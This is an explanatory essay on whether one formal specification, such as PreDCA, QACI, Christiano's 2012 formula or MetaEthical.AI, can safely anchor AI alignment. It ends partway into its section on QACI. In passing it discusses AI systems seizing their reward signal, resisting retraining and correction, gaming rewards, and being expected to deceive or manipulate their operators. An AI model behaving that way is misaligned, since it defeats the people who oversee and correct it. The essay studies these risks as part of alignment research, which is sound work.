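# Can one formal specification of human instructions safely anchor AI alignment?

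## What does it mean to rest alignment on one formal specification?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what people want, including systems far more capable than the people who build them. In most alignment work, researchers train a model, watch how it behaves and correct whatever looks wrong. A smaller group of researchers tries to specify in advance, in mathematics, whom the AI should serve and what that person wants. They would then build a very capable AI to pursue exactly that. One such proposal is PreDCA, by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy. In 2022 a critic described it as "betting everything on a specific mathematical formalization of some instructions".

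In PreDCA, the "instructions" are a procedure for finding out what a human wants, which the designers give the AI once, when they build it. *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (Soto, 2022), the summary to which that criticism was an addendum, describes how the AI would identify the human who created it, then work out what that human wants from what he or she did before the AI existed. A request typed into the finished system would not change the AI's goal. The AI would treat it as, at most, one more fact about the world.

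### The terms

A formal specification defines an AI's goal entirely in mathematics, leaving no words for the AI to interpret. *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*, a statement of purpose from a research organisation that works on such goals, asks for a target "fully made of math". A stock example in discussions of AI risk gives a machine a score of 1 if its owner has coffee and 0 otherwise. This rule looks mathematical, but "has coffee" is still English, as *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?* points out. To make the goal formal, someone would have to restate it as a property of an arrangement of atoms. The post compares this to recognising cats in photographs by formally defining "cat" in terms of pixels, which no working researcher would attempt. Goals about things that are already mathematical, such as winning at Go or proving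 a theorem, don't have this problem.

The coffee score is a very small utility function, a rule U that gives each possible world w a real number U(w), higher for better outcomes. The AI looks for the action a that maximizes the expected value of U. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* writes this quantity as E[U(w) | do(a)] and notes that nobody has yet settled what "do(a)" means. A full specification therefore also needs a way for the AI to form beliefs and a rule for judging what would follow from each action. A mistake in either can change what the AI does, just as a mistake in U can. U also ranks states of the world, and *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* distinguishes such a goal from that of a reinforcement learner, which aims only to collect as much reward signal as it can and may therefore seize control of the signal.

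A direct specification, such as "maximise the number stored in this register" or the coffee score, lists what is wanted. An indirect specification, such as "maximise whatever this person would choose after long reflection", defines a procedure whose output is what people want. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Indirect normativity* gives the example of a definition based on what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Arbital's version defines U(w) as how good the writer would judge the world w to be after an idealised process of reflection. That definition is indirect but not formal, because "judge" and "reflection" are ordinary words. The main work in the proposals discussed here is replacing such words with mathematics.

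Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, wrote out an indirect specification of a utility function. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a critical blog post, compares this kind of specification to defining n as the number of primes below 2 to the power 2^100. This determines n exactly, although no one can compute it exactly. An indirect specification determines a utility function in the same way, and the AI has to estimate the values, much as a mathematician can estimate n without counting the primes.

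The user, sometimes called the "principal", is the human whose wants the specification is meant to identify and serve. In PreDCA, the user is whoever brought the AI into being, who may not be the person using it a year later.

Misspecification is a difference between what the specification defines and what its authors meant. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the examples of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and a textbook vacuum robot that is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt. The robot's best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, forever. A mistake in an indirect specification would be harder to see. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* notes that Christiano's definition requires its authors to choose whose brain to model, from what point in that person's life, in what surroundings,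 and how long to let the model reflect. Any of these choices could change the answer, though they look like technical settings.

A specification can also capture exactly what its writers meant and still be a bad idea, because they meant the wrong thing. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, find it far from obvious that AIs ought to serve human preferences, given that some humans are sociopaths and sadists. This problem is separate from misspecification, which here means failing to capture what the writers meant.

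### A right goal and a machine that pursues it

Even if the definition is flawless, the AI might not pursue it. For example, training might have given it a different goal that matched the intended one in every test. Researchers call the problem of specifying the right goal outer alignment, and the problem of getting the system to adopt that goal inner alignment.

Orthogonal's statement includes a thought experiment for testing a goal separately from the machine that will pursue it. The goal is right if an imaginary mathematical oracle with unlimited computing power would take desirable actions when given it. If the oracle's actions would be terrible, the definition of the goal must be at fault, because the oracle has no bad training and no shortage of time. Designing a real machine that does well enough by the same goal with limited computing power is then a separate job.

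Whether a formal specification can safely anchor alignment depends first on whether its definition is right, and the oracle is the right thing to keep in mind when judging that. Good engineering doesn't protect against a wrong definition, because a machine that pursued it superbly would bring about whatever the formula describes, while one that pursued it poorly might do little.

The distinction is less clear in PreDCA than elsewhere. In the architecture Soto describes, the AI's beliefs about the world and a fixed rule determine everything it does. A corrupted goal could then only take the form of a false belief, such as a mistake about who the user is. But the specification includes the rule for forming that belief, so this would still be a failure of the specification.

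### The simplicity prior

An indirect specification has to pick out one thing from many candidates, such as one person's way of answering questions from all the programs that could produce answers. Observation alone cannot do this, because infinitely many programs reproduce any finite record of observations and then diverge. Christiano's formula, PreDCA and a third proposal called QACI all address this with a simplicity prior, which gives each hypothesis a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so each extra bit halves the weight.

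Suppose three toy programs, A, B and C, are one, two and three bits long and have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. (The example ignores longer programs, which share the remaining weight.) Each program predicts how a certain person will answer a series of yes-or-no questions. A predicts the first answer incorrectly and is eliminated. B has twice the weight of C, so their probabilities are now 2/3 and 1/3. If the next answer contradicts B, only C remains, although it started with the least weight.

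Evidence can therefore outweigh simplicity, provided the rival hypotheses disagree about something the AI observes. If B and C agree about every answer the person ever gives on record and differ only about a question nobody asked, the ratio stays at two to one however long the record grows, and program length alone decides between them. With realistic programs, the ratios are far more lopsided. A hypothesis twenty bits shorter than its rival gets about a million times the weight. Program length also depends on the programming language, so the choice of language is part of the specification too.

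In many cases the rule gives the common-sense answer. In Soto's example, Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato, in that order, from a large and varied basket. "Pick an apple, then a pomegranate, then a strawberry, then a tomato" and "pick red things" both fit what she did perfectly, but the second is much shorter, and most people would call it the better account of what she was after. PreDCA relies on this preference for simplicity when it infers a utility function from behaviour. Christiano's formula uses it to find a person, an idea that a participant in the discussion *What is paul-boxing?* describes as "the simplest model consistent with the observed input/output behavior". For QACI, Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, posit a distribution that gives every object some weight and simpler objects more, and they use it to locate particular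 pieces of data inside a mathematical description of the universe.

However, the rule favors short programs and doesn't refer to what the authors intended. They have to hope, or preferably prove, that their intended hypothesis ranks highest.

### Four proposals, and the usual practice

Christiano's 2012 formula defines the goal as whatever a mathematical model of one particular person would settle on after reflecting for a very long time in an idealised environment. QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval) defines the goal using what a person would have answered if they had received a different question. PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance) has the AI search for the agents that could have prevented its existence, identify its user among them and pursue that user's utility function. Kosoy later reworked PreDCA as physicalist superimitation and then as computational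 superimitation (COSI). An assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a two-player model in which a machine maximises a human's reward function that only the human knows.

The assistance game also rests on a single mathematical definition, but it differs from the other proposals in two ways. It needs no simplicity prior, since the designers supply the machine's starting beliefs about what the human might want. It also doesn't define the human's wants by a long hypothetical procedure. Instead, the machine learns about them as the two players act. The designers fix the game itself, including the set of reward functions the human might have. The machine's objective is always to maximise reward for the human, and only its estimate of that reward changes.

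Developers do not build today's AI systems in any of these four ways. They train a model on people's judgements of its answers, and also train it to follow guidance, written in ordinary language, about how it should behave. They still use the mathematics of utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that the standard methods of learning from human feedback all assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well. A trained reward model, the network that scores a model's answers during such training, could even be called a formal specification, since it consists entirely of arithmetic. But people claim less for it than for those four approaches. It is fitted to ratings, nobody wrote its parameters to mean anything, and few would expect good results from an AI that maximised its score. The written guidance is full of words like "harmful" and "honest", which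 the model has to interpret.

Developers usually align AI by correction, expecting to get things wrong and try again. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* mentions benchmarks and automated auditing tools that measure common failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they would like to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). It also reports an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude trained other models to do better on several public benchmarks. People who write a formal specification hope instead for a definition that stays right however capable the AI becomes, even after people can no longer check its work.

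### What a safe anchor requires

For the rest of a plan to depend on one definition, three conditions must hold. First, the definition must be right in the sense of the oracle test, meaning that an AI that pursued it without limit would do what the authors meant. Whether the definition is right is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on anyone knowing it.

The designers must also be able to know that the definition is right. A formula that was correct by luck would work just as well, but nobody would have good reason to switch the machine on. As in the prime-counting comparison, the designers cannot compute the utility function and look at it, so their confidence has to rest on proofs, simpler cases and argument. Christiano did not think his own formula was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise goal that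 "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences" when an AI pursues it without restriction. That is a much weaker claim than knowing that a goal is right.

Finally, undetected errors must be survivable. A good method for choosing goals does not guarantee this, and the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats it separately from the problem of how an agent could learn what to value. The agenda predicts that systems smarter than humans will, by default, have incentives to manipulate and deceive their operators. It therefore calls for designs that remove those incentives and otherwise tolerate programmers' mistakes.

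The second and third conditions trade off against each other. Norbert Wiener warned in 1960, in a passage quoted by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that if people use a machine whose operation they cannot effectively interfere with, they had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really desire. The warning is conditional, since people who could notice a bad definition and replace it in time could reasonably launch with a merely decent one. "Betting everything" describes the opposite case, in which people get no second attempt and must rely entirely on their confidence in the definition before launch.

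## Why would anyone want an exact formula, and is there anything for it to capture?

The case for an exact formula begins with a worry about what learning does to goals. Orthogonal's researchers expect a powerful AI to improve itself many times over. In their 2023 statement they ask for a goal that is "eventually aligned", meaning that it is right from some point onward. A goal tied to the AI's present concepts, they think, would be right only up to some point. Their argument has four steps:

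1. An AI that improves itself will change its ontology, the set of things and categories in terms of which it models the world.
2. A goal stated in the AI's current concepts may not survive that change.
3. A goal made only of mathematics keeps its meaning whatever the AI comes to believe.
4. Mathematics can point to what people want without listing it.

If all of this is true, designers could write one goal, judge it by the oracle test and leave the rest to engineering. *Formal alignment*, a short post about proposals of this kind, says the main attraction is that the test has an objective answer, which in the limit doesn't depend on the machine doing the maximising.

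### Goals and changing ontologies

A physics example from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) illustrates the worry. A machine that knows only classical physics is meant to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The machine then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model of the world may not mention them at all. Its goal no longer refers to anything in particular. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, which the machine has to resolve before it can make any plans.

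A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal over sensor readings, since the set of possible readings stays the same even when the machine's theories change. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a reading is only a proxy for what people care about, and the machine may manipulate it just as it might manipulate a reward signal.

De Blanc instead proposes translating the goal from the old ontology, O₀, to the new one, O₁. Suppose the designer has defined a utility function U on the states of O₀. Given a map φ from new states to old ones, the machine can score a new state s as U(φ(s)), the utility of the old state it corresponds to. De Blanc lets φ be probabilistic, so one new state can correspond partly to one old state and partly to another. To choose φ, he looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that make each ontology simulate the other as well as possible. Both should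 predict the same effects from every action and the same sensor readings. He measures the mismatch with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and minimises the total.

De Blanc tried this on a toy problem. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers the corridor has five squares. The best φ that his program found matches the ends with the ends, and splits the new middle square about evenly between the two old inner squares. The rightmost square gets a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would expect.

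The goal survived, but this example is an easy case because the right end of the corridor has its own sensor reading, which makes it unmistakable in both ontologies. If the goal had been to stand on the second square from the left, the same φ would give that square a utility of 1 and the new middle square about 0.5, a value that no designer chose. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies.

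How much trouble to expect depends on how far an AI's concepts move from human ones. People's concepts change too. Learning that a solid table is really a pattern of forces leaves most people's goals unchanged, while losing a belief in God can change nearly all of a person's goals. Some researchers hope that different minds studying the same world will settle on much the same concepts, an idea called natural abstraction. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, which compares its author's views with those of the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, considers what follows if that hope fails completely. A faithful translation of a human concept might then be so long in the AI's internal language that it wouldn't fit inside the system. Nobody knows where a real system would fall between the corridor example and this extreme. The evidence supports only the claim that goals stated in current concepts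 may not survive.

The strongest step in the argument is that a self-improving AI will change its ontology, since an agent that could never revise its picture of the world would not be very powerful. It is less clear that anyone has to build an AI that remakes itself beyond human control. Orthogonal's researchers believe that an AI must do this to save the world. One commenter on their statement asked why, and mentioned the opposing view that an amazing future doesn't require it. If people only build AIs that they can retrain after each change of ontology, an approximate goal may be good enough.

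### Why not learn the goal, as machines learn cats?

Trained networks detect cats very well, although nobody can define a cat in terms of pixels. Most people who work in machine learning would ask why human wants should be any different, since an AI could learn them from examples and relearn them when its concepts change.

Large language models have made this reply stronger than it was in 2011. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that such models might approximate the meaning of many evaluative words because they learn to imitate human text. A designer could then refer to "what the user wants" in English, which is far shorter than any formula. But further training by reward may shift the model's use of those words from their ordinary meaning toward whatever earns more reward.

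Cats are also an easy case, because when a cat detector makes mistakes, its owner can collect more pictures and train it again. A detector trained on indoor phone photographs will probably do badly on a drone, and an engineer with access to the network can soon find a picture that looks like an ordinary cat to people but that the network gets wrong. A very capable agent might prevent retraining, since a new goal would interfere with its present one. It therefore has to learn the right target robustly before it is capable enough to resist correction.

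It is hard to ensure that a learner comes to care about what people want before it becomes competent. A photograph contains nearly everything needed to tell whether it shows a cat, but no snapshot of behaviour shows a person's full preferences, because people want very different things in different circumstances. A learner would probably have to try things and watch how people respond, which already takes some competence. It could easily become competent before it cares about what people want, and it might never come to care.

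This is a good reason not to rely on ordinary learning for a very powerful AI, but it supports formulas less than it seems to. A formula is in place from the start, so the order of events is no longer a problem. But if the AI resists correction, nobody can fix the formula after launch either, and it is doubtful that anyone could know beforehand that it was right.

### Does mathematics hold still?

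A mathematical definition doesn't mention atoms or people, so no discovery about atoms or people can change what it means. Several commenters on Orthogonal's statement were unconvinced. One argued that any part of an AI's ontology could drift, including its mathematics, and noted that human philosophers still disagree about the foundations of the subject. The same commenter denied that mathematics could guarantee that an AI's actions would be desirable, and argued that alignment has to be a continuing process because a goal that was right will become wrong as the values and world models of people and machines drift apart. Another commenter described making moral decisions by a fuzzy recognition of features that no simple equation could reproduce, and saw no reason to expect a formula to work for an AI if it would fail as a guide to the commenter's own decisions.

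The objection about foundations is the least worrying. Philosophers disagree about what numbers are, but they agree about what a given program will print, so they would also agree about a goal defined by such a program. The objection about desirability is much stronger, because a formula can have a precise meaning and still describe a bad goal. If the designers wrote down the wrong goal, the AI will keep that mistake through every upgrade. The objection that morality is fuzzy is decisive against a formula that tries to state moral rules, but it has less force against an indirect specification, which would refer to a person and leave the fuzzy judgments to them.

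A goal also has to be about the world, which pure mathematics isn't, so the formula must pick out something in the AI's model of the universe, and this again depends on the AI's ontology. When a commenter suggested that Orthogonal practise on a simpler goal, such as maximising the number of diamonds, its researchers replied that diamonds were harder than alignment, because the formula would have to define a diamond under whatever physics the AI came to believe. They would rather point to a piece of data so unusual that it occurs only once, and QACI builds its goal from how a person affects such data. This makes the problem smaller, because a string of bits is the same in classical and quantum physics, but someone still has to write a rule for when a physical object counts as carrying the string.

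### Pointing without listing

People who first hear about QACI often object that no machine could run the enormous simulations in its definition. *The formal goal is a pointer*, a post from April 2024, answers that this misunderstands what the formula is for. A superintelligent AI will have an excellent model of human values whether or not it is aligned, because people are part of the world it studies. Its designers therefore only need to give it a utility function that "strongly points to" those values, without spelling them out.

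Suppose the designers know that a certain process, however long, would end in what people would want on full reflection, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. The AI can work that out too, and will find a much faster way to the same answer. If the designers are wrong about the process, the AI will also see that, but it will still maximise whatever the formula specifies. Its excellent understanding of human values wouldn't correct the error, because the formula doesn't require it to act on that understanding.

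Everyday language gives some support to the idea of pointing. A commenter on the post linked it to the description theory of meaning, the philosophical view that people refer to things through descriptions. Someone who has never heard of atomic numbers can still refer to gold as the yellow metal that people have prized throughout history and that chemists call "gold". People can even refer to the contents of a closed box without knowing what they are. But these descriptions are in words, so a listener who understands words has to interpret them. The box also illustrates a risk, because "the contents of this box" still refers successfully after somebody swaps them.

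Another commenter on *The formal goal is a pointer* asked about two people who did great harm, Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. They may have had good values underneath and made mistakes that more thought would have prevented. But if their values were wrong, a formula that pointed to either of them would point to the wrong thing. The post's author was 60% confident that nearly everyone would converge on much the same values, given enough rationality and a good decision theory, and admitted that being wrong about this would be "a huge problem". The author took some comfort in expecting that the formula would probably use the values of alignment researchers, who tend to be altruistic. The commenter replied that people could have said the same of Bankman-Fried before his disaster.

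The commenter also worried that values may depend on circumstances. A person living an ordinary life might have good reason to distrust the version of themselves who controlled the universe. The commenter would therefore rather design a social process that most people could justifiably trust, and point the AI to that. This would still be an indirect specification, so the disagreement is over what to point the AI to. The pointer argument depends on the process having a definite and acceptable result.

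### Is there anything at the other end of the pointer?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is always something for an exact formula to capture. In *On the limits of idealized values*, he examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. This is a philosophical theory about what makes things valuable, and an indirect specification based on reflection turns much the same idea into an AI design.

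Carlsmith imagines a robot, Clippy, whose programmers wrote "maximise paperclips" in a slot for its utility function. One can learn what Clippy values by reading the slot, and make Clippy wiser by adding knowledge without changing the slot. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, only a jumble of beliefs, feelings and habits of thought. The idealising procedure has to turn this jumble into values, with nothing independent to check the result against.

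He then imagines "galaxy Joe," a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe prefers a world full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors to a world of happy puppies. The patterns of light compute something present-day Joe has no concepts for, and the best explanation galaxy Joe can offer is an analogy with abstract jazz. He may have seen something precious, or his values may have become alien. An AI following a formula that makes galaxy Joe the judge would build the mirrors in both cases.

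The result may also depend on details of the procedure. Reading the same two books in a different order might leave someone with different values. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a novel with no false statements or bad logic regularly turns its readers into egoists. It isn't clear whether an altruist's ideal self should read it, because the altruist would call it brainwashing, but the ideal self, after reading it, would think it had revealed a better vision of life.

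Letting the person choose the procedure doesn't solve the problem, because they may be torn about this too, or choose badly. If their idealised self chooses instead, the definition becomes circular, because something else has to determine how to idealise the chooser. Requiring the resulting person to approve of the procedure doesn't help either, since someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing.

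A formula can break the circle because it has to specify one definite procedure, but the choice of procedure then looks arbitrary. If the standard is what ten copies of a person would conclude after a thousand years of thought, why not a hundred copies and a billion years? Only indirect specifications have this problem. Someone who writes a fixed list of goals may choose the wrong ones, but doesn't have to decide how a person ought to reflect.

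Carlsmith sees ways to live with this. Many different procedures might converge on the same values, and even if they don't, they may agree about a lot, since very few of his plausible idealised selves would want to fill the world with helium or spend their lives eating bricks. One commenter on the essay defends idealisation as a useful heuristic that people can apply in small steps, with each version of a person approving the next. The first steps would fix the most obvious problems, such as the risk of extinction. The commenter concedes that even the simplest steps involve value judgements, and that the heuristic stops being useful once the urgent problems are solved.

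Partial agreement is more useful to an engineer than to a philosopher who wants to know what is truly valuable. If nearly every reasonable procedure leads to a world that people alive today would be glad of, the choice of procedure matters much less. But an AI that maximises the result of one procedure without limit will also pursue all the details on which the procedures disagree.

### Values that don't fit on one scale

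In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the mathematical form of the goal. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty or beauty, often at the moment of choosing. A preference records only that someone ranks one thing above another, not why. Sometimes a person's reasons don't produce a ranking. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. Some people who face this choice neither prefer one country nor find the two equally good.

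A utility function can't represent such a gap, because it gives each option a number, and of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Treating the two countries as equal would be wrong, because a slightly higher salary in one would then settle the choice, and for many people it wouldn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in people, and conclude that utility functions at best approximate human preferences. They accept the approximation for narrow decisions such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against cost.

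This objection also applies to indirect specifications, because Christiano's formula ends in a utility function, just as a fixed list of scores does. But a model of a whole person at least contains the person's reasons, which a record of choices leaves out. Christiano had in mind something close to aiming at what people would want if they were better informed and had thought harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard that aim as a partial solution that stops working when values change for reasons other than learning. For example, people's values drift, and people deliberately take up new ways of life or adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. The later values are then no better informed than the earlier ones, so aiming at the informed version doesn't determine which to use.

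*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) makes the broadest case against formal goals. It covers training on human feedback, written constitutions, inferring rewards from behaviour, and assistance games, so its arguments need some adapting before they apply to proposals based on reflection. One of them is Hume's point that facts alone never entail what anyone ought to do. A person's choice of one answer over another may express a deep conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding, and the record looks the same in each case.

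An indirect specification handles whims and misunderstandings better than a record of choices does, because reflection would presumably clear up many of them. It still doesn't bridge Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Anyone proposing it has to add the premise that the AI ought to do what a certain person would conclude. They can state that premise openly and defend it, and any other design for an AI also needs some moral premise. But Hume's point rules out presenting the formula as a purely technical solution.

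Spizzirri also relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A designer might respond by giving the AI several separate objectives. Spizzirri answers that the AI must still choose one action, and will do so by weighing the objectives, choosing arbitrarily, or asking a human each time. This is true, but people with plural values must also act. If every choice between such values involves a loss, that counts against all decision-makers, with or without a formula. A designer could instead specify how to settle conflicts among values and leave the values themselves open, which is roughly what an indirect specification does. Spizzirri replies that rules for settling conflicts are themselves values about which people will disagree, so the regress either never ends or ends in an arbitrary choice. Carlsmith reached the same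 difficulty through a different argument, and proposals based on reflection have no complete answer to it.

Spizzirri's remaining argument, that an AI's own activity can change what value words mean, is mainly a problem for fixed lists. Suppose designers tell an assistant to act only with the user's consent, meaning explicit approval. The assistant then becomes so much a part of people's lives that they approve things they would never have accepted from a stranger. "Consent" now has two meanings, and the original rule doesn't distinguish between them. Spizzirri argues that retraining on new data doesn't solve this, because the AI's operation will keep changing the meanings it is trained on. In an indirect specification, the reflecting person can notice the new distinction and decide what to do about it, provided the procedure lets them learn about the new situation.

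Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, adds that AI systems may influence the very values by which people will later judge them. PreDCA partly avoids this problem because it infers what the user wants from earlier behaviour, which the AI can't change. But it therefore ignores any later change in what the user wants, however well justified. Großmann also considers the proposal to align AI with principles produced by a fair process. He finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but thinks it only moves the problem to defining a fair process.

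### MetaEthical.AI, a formula with a theory of ethics inside

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI addresses these philosophical problems. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* introduced it in 2019 as "AIXI for Friendliness". AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and Ku wanted a comparably exact definition of a goal that is good for people. Ku's definition assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including all adult human brains.

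The first stage of the definition selects a decision algorithm for each brain. This algorithm describes the brain in terms of beliefs and preferences, and its structure matches the brain's causal processes. It should also compress the brain's behaviour as well as possible and attribute as much rationality to the person as possible, which philosophers call charity. The second stage gives those beliefs and preferences their meaning. Sense data refer to their own occurrence, and the definition builds other concepts from them by logic and causation. For example, a thought about an external object might have the content "the cause of this and that sensation".

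The definition then derives what each person would value if they were more rational. It covers many ways the person might develop, and gives more weight to those that better satisfy the person's own standards for making decisions without distorting their values in unrelated ways. Finally, it combines different people's values into a social compromise.

Ku wrote all this as a program in setlX, a little-known language based on set theory, so a compiler could check it for bugs. When critics suspected that some steps were only placeholders, Ku invited them to name a function that nobody knew how to compute. Ku knew of one quantity that no program can calculate exactly, which is the length of the shortest program for a piece of data, but thought a finite approximation could replace it. About 42% of the procedures had automated tests, mostly the easier ones, because code for an infinitely powerful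 computer is hard to run on a real one. The tests can reveal programming errors, but they don't show that the program's theory of ethics is true.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written a good deal about philosophical problems in AI safety, asked Ku how the design compares with Christiano's 2012 formula. Dai liked that Christiano's formula is more agnostic about metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. Ku's stronger assumptions worried him, and he did not find them convincing.

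Ku replied that Christiano's approach has a worse problem, because it simulates an entire person, including their biases as well as their moral reasoning. The simulated people might stagnate in their moral blind spots, or their strange surroundings might slowly drive them mad. Even the most virtuous people in history had glaring moral flaws in hindsight, and Ku was not willing to trust anyone's morality with stakes this high. Ku thought it would be cleaner to identify the part of a person that reasons correctly about ethics and extrapolate only that. Ku accepted that a built-in theory could be brittle, and suggested checking it against what people mean by "ought" and, ideally, programming a theory that could correct itself.

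Christiano's less committed design is probably safer against one kind of error. If Ku's theory of ethics is false, the mistake is part of the goal, and nobody inside the definition can reject it unless the hoped-for self-correction works. The person in Christiano's formula can change their mind about metaethics while reflecting. Carlsmith once made a similar argument for relying on idealised reflection for the time being. If moral truth exists independently of people, reflection is their best chance of finding it, and if it depends on their idealised attitudes, reflection determines it. He later came to think this agnosticism is less harmless than it looks, because metaethical questions affect so many other moral questions along the way. *Is metaethics unnecessary given intent aligned AI*, partly a response to Dai, asks more generally whether people can usefully separate metaethics from alignment.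 Christiano's formula partly separates them by leaving metaethics to the simulated person, which is an advantage only if that person reflects well.

Ku's formula is also vulnerable to changes in ontology. A commenter on *New Metaethical AI Summary and Q and A at UC Berkeley* noticed that its social compromise depends on how the ontology divides up outcomes. For example, suppose a compromise measures disagreement by counting the pairs of outcomes that two people rank in opposite orders. If one prefers tea and the other coffee, that is one disagreement. If the ontology treats coffee in a red cup and coffee in a blue cup as different outcomes, the same dispute counts twice, although neither person cares about the cup's color. Ku answered that the initial version assumes that something else, such as an oracle or the AI's own world model, supplies the ontology.

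## How can a person's considered judgement be written as a formula?

Unlike Ku's program, Christiano's 2012 formula and QACI contain no theory of ethics. They only have to pick out one person and define what that person would conclude under conditions that will never arise. Christiano does this with a compressed model of a brain and an imaginary computer, while QACI changes one file in a mathematical model of the universe.

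### A brain and an unlimited computer

Christiano starts with a record of what goes into one person's brain and what comes out. Participants in a 2012 discussion of the formula, *formalizing value extrapolation*, took this record to be neuroimaging data. The formula then defines H, the mathematical stand-in for the person, as the simplest program that reproduces the record. The definition describes a brute-force search through all possible programs, but nobody has to run the search.

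The hope is that the shortest program that reproduces the record does what the brain does. A program that stored the record piece by piece would be enormous, while one that captured the brain's workings could be much shorter and should keep behaving like the person in situations the record doesn't cover. A garbled copy of the brain would fail because it would predict the record badly. But *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) had already warned that the shortest program might be something else, such as a description of the whole universe with the person somewhere inside it.

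The formula then gives H somewhere to think by connecting it to T, an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory. T is easy to define. Christiano noted in *formalizing value extrapolation* that it could be a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, or a version of the programming language Python with unlimited memory. H types in a program, T runs it, and H sees the output, however much computation it took.

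If H accidentally starts a program that never finishes, the formula never yields a value. Christiano suggested that T could interrupt any program that runs for more than, say, a million years. But H must eventually be able to run computations of any length, so no fixed limit can apply throughout. One commenter proposed giving T an extra instruction that reports whether a given program will ever stop. An imaginary computer can do this for every program, although no real one can. The extra instruction would make the formula harder for the AI to reason about.

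When H has finished thinking, it outputs a single number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. Christiano doesn't require H to write out a utility function that scores every possible world. The number's definition is fixed, but the AI can still influence its value because H can use T to simulate whole worlds, including the AI's. Suppose H watches the simulated AI and outputs 0.9 if it cures a disease and 0.2 if it does nothing. The simulated AI runs the same program as the real one, so both make the same choice, and the real AI makes the number 0.9 by choosing the cure. H could even use the number to get the AI to replace itself with a better-designed agent.

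A commenter worried that the AI might exploit this link to make H settle for an easy standard. Another participant answered that H's program should take no input from the AI, and that simulating the AI is dangerous in the same way as running any other unsafe AI inside T. The formula's safety therefore depends partly on H's caution, since the definition of T doesn't stop H from running a dangerous program.

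Christiano considered the formula inadequate and didn't recommend building any of this. In the discussion he said that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that people could now state their objections concretely.

### Would the person think well?

Christiano's post opens with an informal example in which the person has a hundred years to reflect. A commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* compared this to kidnapping someone, locking them in a box and telling them to spend the rest of their life on one obvious moral question. The prisoner might become resentful, fall mentally ill after the first ten years and give the wrong answer out of spite, and an accurate simulation of the prisoner would do the same.

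Christiano replied that H would have unlimited computing power and would probably begin by making its surroundings very pleasant. It could also find companions by copying itself, emulating other people or searching simulations of worlds like Earth. He conceded that H's values might change in other ways. H would soon notice that its computer was impossibly powerful, conclude that its situation was hypothetical, and perhaps change its mind about how much people in hypothetical situations matter.

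Other commenters doubted that one person could manage this. H would have to work out alone how to create other minds, organise them into a productive society and keep everyone's values from drifting, including its own. It could also put off the question forever and enjoy itself. Simulating the Earth to find companions would mean simulating the Earth's suffering too, which a decent person might refuse to do. Another commenter asked what would happen if people's real values were largely selfish. H might then direct the AI to serve the simulated people instead of the biological ones.

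These problems could arise even if the mathematics were correct. H could model the person perfectly and the formula could have an exact value, but isolation and unlimited power might have changed the person beyond recognition before they produced that value.

The choice of what to simulate also matters. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger, which makes its author less charitable and less clear-headed. That is a reason to leave hunger out, but the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, seems to be part of what makes people care about others. Christiano's definition avoids some of this choice, because the search for the simplest program determines what goes into H. The designers must still decide what H feels while it is connected to T, and no record of the person's actual life can settle that.

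### QACI's question in a file

Tamsin Leake, who founded Orthogonal, and Julia Persson wanted QACI to be a formula that refers to a real person during a real period before anyone switches the AI on. It contains no model of a brain. They published the mathematics in 2023. Leake also wrote a companion dialogue that explains the mathematics through fictional characters and credits PreDCA with the idea of serving a past version of the user.

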